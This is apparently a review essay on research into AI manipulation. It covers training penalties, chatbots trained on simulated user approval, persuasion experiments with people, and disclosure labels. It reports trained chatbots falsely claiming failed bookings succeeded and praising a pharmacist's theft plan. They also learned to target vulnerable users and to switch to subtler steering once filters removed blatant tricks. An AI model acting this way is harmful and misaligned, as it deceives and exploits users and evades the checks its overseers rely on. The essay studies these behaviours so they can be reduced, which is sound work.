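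Even a full count of the aligned strategies wouldn't show whether the displacement was benign, because some of them are manipulative by other standards. Besides anchoring, the aligned list includes appeals to guilt and fear, time pressure, scarcity, exploiting confirmation bias, and priming, which Wei and colleagues describe as "often unconscious". In the vitamin sale, the penalty would catch the midnight deadline because it is false. It probably wouldn't catch the question about who will look after the customer's children, or the very expensive bottle that makes the next one look cheap. A shop that used this penalty could end up with a chatbot that never lies but routinely uses guilt and fear to sell to parents.

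Another problem is that the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, plays the juror, detects the strategies to be penalised, and counts them in the final results. Any rewording that the model fails to detect therefore escapes both the penalty and the final count. For example, the unpenalised prosecutor told the juror that the evidence put the probability of guilt above 90 per cent, while the penalised one said that the most honest interpretation of the case was a straightforward one. The second statement may be a fair summary, or it may be a politer way of telling the juror what to decide.

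Wei and colleagues checked the judge by having doctoral students review its verdicts on 30 games. The students agreed with 95 per cent of the verdicts (a kappa of 0.81). This is good agreement, but they were reviewing the judge's answers rather than labelling the games from scratch. The games came from untrained models and from penalised models halfway through training, so the check doesn't cover the final models, which had been trained the longest to satisfy the judge.

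### Filters and the approval of simulated users

The clearest example of harmful displacement comes from an earlier paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). Months before OpenAI had to withdraw an over-flattering version of GPT-4o, the researchers trained chatbots to please simulated users. Most of their experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that had already had safety training. Another model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round of training, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as if users had given them a thumbs up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as if users had given them a thumbs down.

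| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage it |
| Booking assistance | A booking fails where the user can't see it | To claim that it worked, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks and make the user more likely to do it |
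| Political questions | A user reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The chatbots learned these behaviours within a few rounds. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was considering stealing medication from work to sell. The chatbot called the plan clever, told her how to hide it, and described the theft as borrowing against her future winnings.

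Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging harmful habits, so Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy setting with a mixture of users. Some were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and rated this encouragement highly, while the others preferred sensible advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from notes about their character and to encourage their harmful habits, while behaving well with nearly everyone else.

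In another version, the notes didn't mention gullibility, but vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to tell them apart by colour preference. When both groups started with identical messages and the chatbot had to tell them apart by talking to them, it behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent of those with the others. This is the combination of personalisation and another mechanism that worried El-Sayed and colleagues. It also makes a manipulation rate easy to misread. If a chatbot manipulates only the vulnerable 2 per cent of users, the average rate over all users will be at most 2 per cent, which could easily be indistinguishable from a judge's false positives.

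Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75 per cent of the total, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also had GPT-4o-mini act as a filter and remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. They tried four versions:

- a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour;
- a longer set of written principles;
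- a five-point scale of harm, with removal of anything above two;
- the general instruction, but with the harmful conversations kept as examples of what to avoid.

The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from learning to falsely claim that a booking had gone through. Instead, the chatbot learned to cast doubt on the user's plans, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This happened even though the filter had access to the failed booking and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception.

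Chatbots without a filter sometimes discouraged bookings too, but the filter encouraged this technique by removing the easier one of inventing a ticket. Users might also take longer to discover the deception. Someone with a fictitious ticket will find out at the airport, but someone who was talked out of going to New York may never learn that the booking system was broken. This resembles the move to better-hidden cheating that Xu describes.

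The filters failed for different reasons in different settings. In the booking and action-advice settings, GPT-4o-mini missed much of the subtle steering, so the chatbot kept learning from it. In the therapy and political settings, the conversations that passed the filter were much less harmful than the chatbot's usual output, but the chatbot still became harmful. Williams and colleagues conclude that it could learn harmful behaviour from borderline cases alone. In the vitamin shop, a filter could remove every blatant guilt trip and leave only remarks such as "I'm sure your family relies on you". If customers who hear those remarks buy more, training could still teach the chatbot to guilt-trip people.

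Standard tests did little to reveal the problem. On two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test, the trained chatbots often scored about the same as before, and those that targeted only the vulnerable 2 per cent were indistinguishable from the original model. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not fix the behaviour in the therapy setting, so a developer who relied on the scores would have thought the remedy had worked.

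Suppression led to more subtle manipulation in the booking setting, but apparently to better arguments in the Old Bailey one. This may be because the prosecutors had an honest way to earn points, since most cases came with real evidence of guilt. The booking assistant had almost no honest way to earn a good rating, because the user disliked hearing about the error and the error message told the chatbot not to suggest booking again. Once lying no longer earned a good rating, the main way left to get one was to distract or discourage the user.

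If this explanation is right, a developer can partly predict what kind of displacement a penalty will cause by asking whether an honest system could also score well. A chatbot selling a good product at a fair price has true things to say, but if the product is useless, penalising one trick will probably produce another. The explanation is untested, because the two experiments also differ in their models, training methods and detectors. Someone could test it by giving prosecutors cases with strong and weak evidence, applying the same penalty, and comparing what they switch to.

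### Models competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) add commercial and political competition, though they didn't try a penalty. They had pairs of messages compete for an audience of 20 simulated people with different personalities, all played by GPT-4o-mini. The messages were sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements or social media posts. They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the messages the audience preferred. In one version, the models also learned to predict what the audience would say about each message.

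The researchers report that misleading content increased even though they had instructed the models to be truthful and stick to the source material. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78.

Most of the percentage increases start from a low base. The largest, 188.6 per cent, is for disinformation on social media, which rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of Qwen's posts. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose from 2.28 to at most 2.60 per cent. The summary figures for elections mix the two models, pairing Llama's gain of 4.9 percentage points in vote share with Qwen's 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation. Llama's disinformation rose by 26.2 per cent, so the conclusion still holds.

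Deception didn't always help, either. Qwen's misleading sales pitches became 57 per cent more common in one version of the training, but its success with customers hardly changed. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation, which fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent in the version with audience comments. But the share of its posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour rose from 0.98 to 1.37 per cent, which a developer who checked only for disinformation would have missed.

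El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent. The misrepresentation that the judge detected explains little of this preference. It appeared in only 2.6 per cent of the trained model's pitches. Even if all of those had won, when half would have won by chance, they would account for at most 1.3 of the 6.2 percentage points above an even split. The rest came from better writing, honest selling points, or exaggerations that the judge let through, such as vague references to "high-quality materials". A penalty on misrepresentation might therefore have reduced the model's advantage very little. That would be good for customers if the rest of the advantage was honest, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it was.

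### Penalising false beliefs instead of techniques

A developer could instead penalise a model based on what the listener ends up believing. The house-selling task that Wei and colleagues borrowed suits this approach because the truth is known. In the task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, and the facts concern five features, such as whether the house has a garage and whether it is quiet. The task comes from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, by Abdulhai and colleagues (2025). Wei and colleagues describe that paper's mitigation as a reward specific to deception.

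A belief-based penalty might work as follows. Suppose the house stands beside a railway and the buyer initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it is quiet. If the seller says it is quiet and the buyer's estimate rises to 90 per cent, the estimate is now 40 points further from the truth, and the seller loses 0.4 times a chosen weight. If the seller says only that Sunday mornings are lovely there, and the estimate rises to 80 per cent, the seller loses 0.3 times the weight. A detector of false statements would miss the remark about Sundays, though it would catch the lie.

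The next table compares this penalty with one based on Wei and colleagues' list.

| What the seller does | Penalty on listed techniques | Penalty on false beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the house is quiet, and the buyer believes it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Claims the house is quiet, and the buyer doesn't believe it | Catches it | Misses it |
| Mentions only the peaceful Sundays | Probably misses it | Catches it |
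| Tells the buyer that the decision is already made | Catches it | Misses it |
| Asks how the buyer could deny the children a garden | Probably misses it | Misses it |

The belief-based penalty better handles a switch from lies to selective truths, because it applies however the seller misled the buyer. It also doesn't penalize honest persuasion, so a seller can talk enthusiastically about a real garage without losing points. But it addresses only deception, so a model trained with it may turn to pressure or guilt.

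It also needs its own list of facts to ask the buyer about. Someone has to choose them, and a seller could still mislead the buyer about anything left out, such as damp or the neighbours. Making the list is manageable for a house with five features, but a general-purpose chatbot talks about all kinds of subjects, and often nobody has established the truth.

The formula for the penalty also matters. If the penalty depends on how much the conversation worsened the buyer's beliefs, a seller can leave an existing mistake uncorrected without being penalized. If it depends on how wrong the buyer is at the end, the seller has a reason to correct mistakes, including ones it didn't cause. The second formula seems right for a doctor's chatbot, but a shop might object to a penalty for everything its customers misunderstand.

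Using both penalties would catch more than using either alone, because each catches cases the other misses. Both would still miss the question about the children unless the developer added guilt to the list of forbidden techniques.

### Simulated listeners

A training program can ask a simulated buyer about its beliefs after every conversation, thousands of times a day. Doing this with real people would be slow and expensive, and in therapy conversations it would also be unethical. Williams and colleagues argue that their results don't require the simulated users to be typical, since a chatbot can learn to target even a small minority of people who respond as the simulated users do. This is a good defence of the finding that training on approval can teach a chatbot to manipulate, but it doesn't show how often that will happen.

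How the researchers set up the listener also affects which techniques a model learns. Wei and colleagues told their juror that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but that whatever it revealed "is always true". With that assurance, a juror has little reason to doubt a surprise confession. In the theory behind Cheng and You's work, a rational juror's average belief can't change if it started out correct. In the example with 100 defendants, the juror ends at 50 per cent for 20 of them and zero for the other 80, which averages to the original 10 per cent. The stubborn juror went from 10 to 96 per cent on average. Part of the rise is because the researchers chose 10 per cent to make the juror stubborn, not to match the share of Old Bailey defendants who were guilty. The theory also assumes a juror who allows for the prosecutor's methods, while this one was told to trust what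 it heard.

Belief coercion may also be a product of the setup. The juror has to state its belief as a decimal, so a prosecutor who tells it that the probability of guilt is now 98 per cent gives it a number to copy. A human juror would probably find this odd. A penalty on belief coercion could then remove a technique that mainly works on language models, without reducing the techniques a prosecutor would use on people.

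Cheng and You compared their simulated listener, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with human judgement by having 45 people read 149 conversations and assess how its views changed. These people found the changes mostly reasonable in direction and size. But they were judging the listener's reaction to an argument, not hearing the argument themselves with money or a decision at stake.

The conversations were also short. The prosecutors had three turns, and Williams and colleagues' main settings had one or two. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten turns, but training became unstable and the chatbots didn't become much more harmful than in the short version. Simulated customers also don't remember earlier conversations, so they can't learn to distrust a shop that announces the same midnight deadline every evening.

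## Experiments with people on manipulative techniques and influence

Training a chatbot on simulated customers shows what it learns to say, but not what influences people. Suppose the vitamin shop's developer removes most of the chatbot's guilt trips and false deadlines. If real customers then buy less often, those techniques were causing some of the sales; otherwise, customers were buying for other reasons.

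Akbulut and colleagues came closest to testing this. They asked 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India to consider a policy, an investment or a food supplement, and about two-thirds of them discussed it with Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro.

### Three conditions, eight cues

Participants rated their view of a topic from 0 to 100, learned more about it in a randomly assigned way, and rated their view again. In two conditions, they talked with a model that the researchers had given a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one of these, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative techniques. In the other, they didn't ask for any techniques and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. In the control condition, participants read short arguments on cards. The cards also favoured one side, so the study compares a one-sided conversation with one-sided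 reading.

Participants then had two chances to act on their view.

| Topic | What people judged | Action without money | Action with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | A policy, such as police use of live facial recognition | Signing a petition | Giving part of a bonus to a campaign group |
| Finance | How to split an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one | Asking to see a financial adviser | Staking an extra $1 on the chosen split |
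| Health | Two supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects | Asking to see a health adviser | Giving up part of a bonus for a trial supply |

People thought these offers were real, but the researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and explained this afterwards.

A belief counted as flipped if someone who started on the opposite side of 50 from the model's goal crossed over. It counted as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned towards the goal moved at least half the remaining distance. For example, a person who started at 60 had to reach 80.

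An LLM judge looked for eight manipulative cues in the model's replies:

- appeals to guilt;
- appeals to fear that exaggerate or invent a danger;
- othering and maligning, or blaming and disparaging an out-group;
- doubt about one's environment, such as the news or the people nearby;
- doubt about one's own perception, which includes gaslighting;
- false promises;
- pressure to conform;
- false urgency or scarcity.

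The judge was 94.8 per cent accurate on clear examples that experts had labelled. On harder cases, taken from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it matched people's labels only 57.3 per cent of the time. Experts who reviewed a few of these harder cases agreed slightly more with the judge than with laypeople (0.15 against −0.046 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance). Akbulut and colleagues take this to mean that the judge applies a more stable concept of manipulation than laypeople do. But 0.15 is close to chance, so the result may only show that there is little agreement about hard cases. The counts are therefore better evidence about blatant cues than about subtle ones.

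### How to read an odds ratio

Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. In the finance task, some people started out preferring the fund that the model or the cards argued against. Among those who talked to the model that was told to manipulate, 327 switched funds and 175 didn't, so the odds of switching were 327/175, or 1.87. Among those who read the cards, 153 switched and 282 didn't, so the odds were 0.54. The odds ratio is 1.87/0.54, or about 3.4.

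People were a little under twice as likely to switch with the model (65 per cent) as with the cards (35 per cent). The figure of 3.4 is the ratio of the odds of switching, not of the probabilities, and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

### Far fewer cues, similar influence

In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained at least one cue when the researchers told it to manipulate, compared with 8.8 per cent when they gave it only the goal, a relative drop of about 70 per cent. The next table gives the published counts as percentages and shows the results for influence.

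| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Given only the goal | Cards | Significant difference between the model conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% | No |
| Policy: belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% | No |
| Policy: signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% | No |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% | No |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% | Yes |
| Finance: belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% | No |
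| Finance: asked for adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% | No |
| Finance: staked money | 62% | 60% | 52% | No |
| Health: belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% | Yes |
| Health: belief flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% | Yes |
| Health: asked for adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% | No |
| Health: paid for trial | 11% | 10% | 10% | No |

Nine of the twelve outcomes, including all four on policy, didn't differ significantly between the two model conditions. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that a model that uses more manipulative cues isn't necessarily more successful, so propensity can't be used to measure efficacy.

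That seems right, but the cues may still have had an effect. On policy, the gap between 49 and 46 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −3 to +10 points, calculated from the counts. The goal-only model beat the cards by 14 points, so the instruction to manipulate could have added quite a lot to that, or nothing. Before rounding, the model told to manipulate also did at least slightly better on all twelve outcomes. Each person counts towards three of those outcomes, so the results aren't independent, but they suggest a small effect rather than none.

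Even a small effect might not come from the eight cues. The goal-only prompt was the only one with an instruction not to deceive, so the model told to manipulate may have had a larger effect because it made things up, and inventing a statistic, for example, isn't one of the cues.

The exceptions in finance and health, where the instruction made a significant difference, are hard to interpret. The judge counted cues only in the policy conversations, so nobody knows how much more often the model manipulated people in the other two domains.

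On health topics, the goal-only model may simply have been dull. It was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs, and people rated its knowledge 2.78 out of 5, compared with 3.32 for the model told to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety guardrails on health topics made the conversations less engaging. The cards may also have been unusually convincing because the researchers presented them as focus group reviews. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, reports that the AI was least effective at manipulating people on health. The cards and the guardrails may explain that result as much as people's caution about their health does.

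On policy, people rated the two versions almost equally helpful (4.24 and 4.25) and the manipulative one slightly less balanced (3.50 against 3.70). User ratings alone would hardly reveal that one version used manipulative cues more than three times as often.

Results also varied between countries. On policy and health, people in India were less likely than people in the UK and the US to strengthen their beliefs, but more likely to act. A developer who measured only beliefs could therefore misjudge how much a model affects what people do.

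### Fear and guilt, othering and doubt

Akbulut and colleagues also found that people were less likely to change their beliefs or act as the model encouraged when a conversation contained appeals to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when it contained othering or doubt about their environment.

If these cues caused the differences, a ban on fear and guilt would remove techniques that backfire, and might make a model more persuasive. But the model may have used fear when someone was already resisting. A shop that offers discounts only to reluctant customers will find that discounts are correlated with lost sales, even if each discount makes a sale more likely. The topic could matter too, since appeals to fear probably suit facial recognition better than railways.

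The researchers did not correct these correlations for multiple tests. At the usual threshold, about one test in twenty comes out significant when there is no real correlation, so some of the results may be flukes. They also revised the correlations after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. A better test would randomly assign people to get the same arguments with or without a guilt trip.

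### A hidden goal with and without a list of strategies

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, using choices that could hurt the person making them. They gave 233 people imaginary problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Harmful purchases included a suspiciously cheap product that didn't exist and one with hidden subscription fees, while harmful ways of coping included self-blame.

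People discussed the options with one of three versions of GPT-4o for at least ten turns. One version tried to help, another had the hidden goal of steering them towards a particular harmful option, and the third had the same hidden goal and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology.

| Result | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful purchase | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
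| Switched to a harmful way of coping | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive (purchases) | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for harmful purchases, 35.8 per cent with the neutral version and 62.3 per cent with the hidden-goal version, but the pattern is the same. The hidden goal greatly increased harmful choices, and adding the list of strategies had no detectable further effect. The list did make more people suspicious, although 78.9 per cent of those who discussed purchases with the version that included it still found that version helpful.

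People moved towards options that were bad for them, which complicates the idea that manipulation doesn't work. The study also doesn't show that techniques are unimportant. Sabour and colleagues told both manipulative versions to consider the person's emotions and vulnerabilities before replying, and gave them the person's personality traits, so the version without the list may have used much the same techniques anyway. With about 39 people in each group, the study was also too small to detect small differences.

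The version with the list mostly chose pleasant strategies. "Pleasure induction" appeared in 45.8 per cent of its replies about emotional problems, and guilt trips in 5.1 per cent. False urgency never exceeded 3 per cent. Removing the hidden goal would have affected all of these replies and a rule against guilt and urgency only a few, which favours weakening the incentive to influence people over penalising techniques one by one.

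### What persuades people

Political experiments suggest why a model can drop many manipulative cues and stay persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in the UK discuss political issues with 19 language models. They randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies, such as storytelling, appealing to the listener's moral values, or presenting facts and evidence. For comparison, they used a basic prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as possible.

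The prompt to use facts worked best, moving people's views by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Appeals to moral values did worse than the basic prompt, as did deep canvassing, a political campaigning technique that relies on long, sympathetic conversations. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

Personalisation added less than half a point on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Both results fit El-Sayed and colleagues' decision to rank personalisation lowest, but these averages could hide a large effect on a few vulnerable people.

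Elections show much the same pattern. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had models argue for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and in the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations changed people's preferences more than video adverts typically do. According to a press release from Nature Asia, facts and evidence about policy persuaded people more than talk about the candidates' personalities.

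These experiments show that a model can be very persuasive by making many factual claims, so it could still persuade people effectively if a developer banned guilt trips. They don't show that honest argument is more persuasive than manipulation, because none of them compared facts with guilt trips or false deadlines.

The models' claims are often wrong. In the 2025 UK experiments, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and 62 per cent of those claims were accurate. With other prompts, it made fewer than ten, and 78 per cent were accurate. By these figures, the prompt to use facts roughly doubled the number of true claims per conversation and more than quadrupled the number of false ones. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, the models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Commentators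 quoted by Nature Asia note that instructions to be truthful did not prevent this imbalance.

### AI against debaters and fundraisers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether skilled people could persuade as well as AI models. Their experiments covered 18,978 conversations, and they didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and had about eight paid hours to prepare. The AI moved people's views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

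The debaters took about 95 seconds to write each reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it did no better than debaters who had received another round of coaching. The restriction cut the AI's influence by about 30 per cent without forbidding any technique, but people also felt they had learned less.

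The number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between groups of conversations, compared with 75 per cent for the number of accurate claims. These are correlations between averages, and the restriction changed length and speed as well as the number of claims, so they don't prove that the claims caused the persuasion.

The AI was also better at getting people to donate. People who talked to it gave 21.3 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than a control group did, while those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more. The researchers had told the model to explain what a donation would achieve. Participants also rated it higher for stirring emotion, making them anticipate regret, and getting them to commit step by step, any of which could be manipulative in some conversations. But they rated it higher on everything, so these ratings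 may only reflect how convinced they felt.

### Claims that look like evidence

These results pose a problem for rules that target techniques, because a chatbot that makes many claims resembles a helpful expert, and people can't easily tell when the claims are false. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether people thought the persuader had lied (0.05).

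A conversation full of claims could be rational persuasion, misrepresentation or cherry-picking, depending on whether the claims are true and fairly chosen. The sheer number of claims might also be manipulative, depending on why it persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three explanations: each claim may add a little to the case, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener, or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing them. In the last case, the model is exploiting a mental shortcut, much as a false deadline does. The researchers can't tell these explanations apart, so nobody yet knows whether a rule against flooding people with claims would target manipulation or just thorough answers.

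A rule against false claims is easier to defend, and developers may be able to enforce part of it. In the 2025 experiments, an LLM with web search rated the accuracy of claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. This kind of check wouldn't catch cherry-picking and would work less well for claims about a shop's own stock and prices.

Such a rule might also reduce persuasiveness only slightly. Training open-source models on successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points without significantly changing how persuasive the models were. In another test, a model told to use fabricated information became no more persuasive, but this is weak evidence because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points. Choosing the replies that a reward model predicted would be most persuasive made models more persuasive and slightly less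 accurate. This is a milder version of the fabrication that Wei and colleagues saw in their prosecutors.

If a developer removed a model's false claims and the model stayed about as persuasive, the result would be benign displacement, provided that the true claims were a fair selection. We can't tell from Akbulut and colleagues' experiment whether something similar happened when their model used fewer cues, because they didn't count its false claims or its good arguments.

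### Why fewer techniques might still matter

Suppressing manipulative techniques is worthwhile even if people end up being influenced about as much, because the process harm to someone like the vitamin buyer doesn't depend on what she buys. If a developer can remove that harm without reducing the shop's sales, customers are better off and the shop has little reason to object.

If a guilt trip changes nobody's mind, though, a critic can ask what harm it did. It can lead people to the same decision for worse reasons. For example, a customer who buys vitamins out of guilt may not know what dose she needs or when to stop taking them. A guilt trip can also upset people who don't give in to it.

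Akbulut and colleagues' results can't be used to test the first answer, because participants were asked whether the model seemed balanced and helpful, and their replies are weak evidence of how well they reasoned.

Focusing on process harm does less to address mass political persuasion, for people who mainly worry about that, because a campaign that never uses guilt or fear could still sway many voters with a one-sided selection of facts.

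### Short, paid conversations

Almost all of this evidence comes from people paid to have a conversation. The median conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments on political views lasted 14 minutes. Few people would choose to argue about policy with a chatbot for that long, so the studies probably overstate how much presenting many facts would persuade people in everyday life. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which few shoppers would expect.

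The effects also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, a median of 10 months after the political conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. An earlier follow-up was less reassuring, since 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

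Single-session experiments probably understate the effects of other kinds of manipulation. Guilt works best on people who care what the speaker thinks, and a participant who has just met a chatbot has little reason to. A companion app that someone has confided in for a year can exploit loneliness or loyalty in ways these experiments couldn't reproduce. Fear and guilt might be associated with less belief change among strangers but still be effective in a long relationship.

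Ethical constraints also limit the evidence. Akbulut and colleagues could use only small bonuses and invented products as stakes, and Sabour and colleagues excluded people with mental or physical health conditions who might be vulnerable to distress. Excluding them was right, but it left out some of the people whom the chatbots in Williams and colleagues' study learned to target.

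## Experiments on disclosing AI identity and persuasive intent

People often can't tell from a conversation alone that a chatbot has slanted the facts, so another approach is to warn them. The vitamin shop could display any of four notices, and each should help the customer in a different way.

| Notice | Possible wording in the shop | How it should help |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | "You are talking to an AI." | She trusts the speaker less |
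| Intent | "This chatbot's job is to sell you the premium bottle." | She thinks of counterarguments |
| Sponsorship | "The maker of this brand pays us to recommend it." | She discounts the recommendation |
| Technique | "This message uses guilt." | She recognises the trick and resists it |

A notice could change her opinion of the chatbot without changing what she buys, so a good trial measures both.

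### Predictions from older research

Older psychology research gives some reason for optimism. In 1961, William McGuire proposed that meeting a weakened argument helps people resist a stronger one later, much as a vaccine prepares the body for an infection. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) reports that a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains confirmed the effect, and that the protection extended to arguments people had not been warned about. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) report in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* that the average effects in that meta-analysis were about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations, which is modest but useful.

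Research on forewarning has found that people who recognise that someone wants to persuade them tend to resist, for example by arguing back in their heads. This implies that a disclosure helps only if it reveals a motive they hadn't already recognised.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that disclosure can backfire in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins, with help from advisers who had a better view of it. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they expected people to discount their advice or felt that the warning excused the exaggeration. People did discount the advice, but not enough to cancel out the extra exaggeration, so disclosure made their estimates worse.

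Smith and colleagues also cite evidence that disclosure can make people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust, perhaps because refusing it would look like an accusation.

### Telling people that the speaker is an AI

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested identity labels on written messages. In July 2024, they showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label.

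On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points out of 100. Support rose 0.1 points more with the AI label than with no label (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), and 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human one (−2.9 to 0.8). Neither difference was significant. The AI label therefore probably removed less than a fifth of the messages' effect compared with no label, if it removed any. It also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

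The label may have offset some distrust by calling the AI an expert, which a legal notice wouldn't do. Earlier results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when a label named an AI as the author. In another, participants thought the AI less competent than a human adviser but were just as willing to use its advice.

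*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a prominent "AI-generated" label in live conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, using the fact-heavy prompt that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025. The chatbot moved people's views by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it. The results rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

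Almost everyone who saw the label remembered it, but they learned little from it, because even without the label, 98 to 99 per cent of participants said they had talked to an AI chatbot. The percentage was the same in every group. Some 29.5 per cent of those who saw no label thought they remembered one.

This doesn't explain the result for written messages, where the label did inform people. In Gallegos and colleagues' study, only 31 per cent of the unlabelled group thought an AI had written the message, compared with 94.6 per cent of those who saw the AI label. Participants apparently didn't much mind who had written it. The researchers suggest that arguments based on facts may be credible whatever their source.

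An identity notice might matter more when a message's persuasiveness depends on who the speaker appears to be, as when the vitamin chatbot poses as a pharmacist, but neither trial had a chatbot claim to be human.

### Telling people that it wants to persuade them

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave a third group the same AI label with an explanation below it that stated which position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions, and revealed that one of them was to hide its goal. The chatbot then moved people's views by only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. The explanation's estimated effect on persuasion was negative for all 60 policies. People also reported more counter-arguing, as forewarning research would predict, but they reported it after giving their final views, so the study can't show that counter-arguing caused the resistance.

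A much vaguer warning may work about as well. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested warnings that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may emphasise one side of an issue. Its two experiments involved 3,208 Americans, one on housing policy with GPT-4.1 and the other on 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. On average, the warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1 per cent (confidence interval 36.8 to 59.5 per cent). Also telling some people in the Grok experiment which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference. Perhaps people mainly need a reminder that a chatbot can be set up to persuade them.

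The 48.1 per cent figure is less certain than its interval suggests. The average reduction was 2.1 points, while people without a warning changed their views by an average of 8.4 points, which would make the reduction about a quarter. The two calculations weight the topics differently, and the 8.4-point average is itself very imprecise. The paper also hasn't been peer reviewed.

Pride could explain part of the effect in both studies. Someone who has just read that a chatbot is meant to change their mind may not want to admit that it did. Orchinik and Rand's housing experiment included a decision about a real donation, but they averaged it with the answers to four questions about attitudes.

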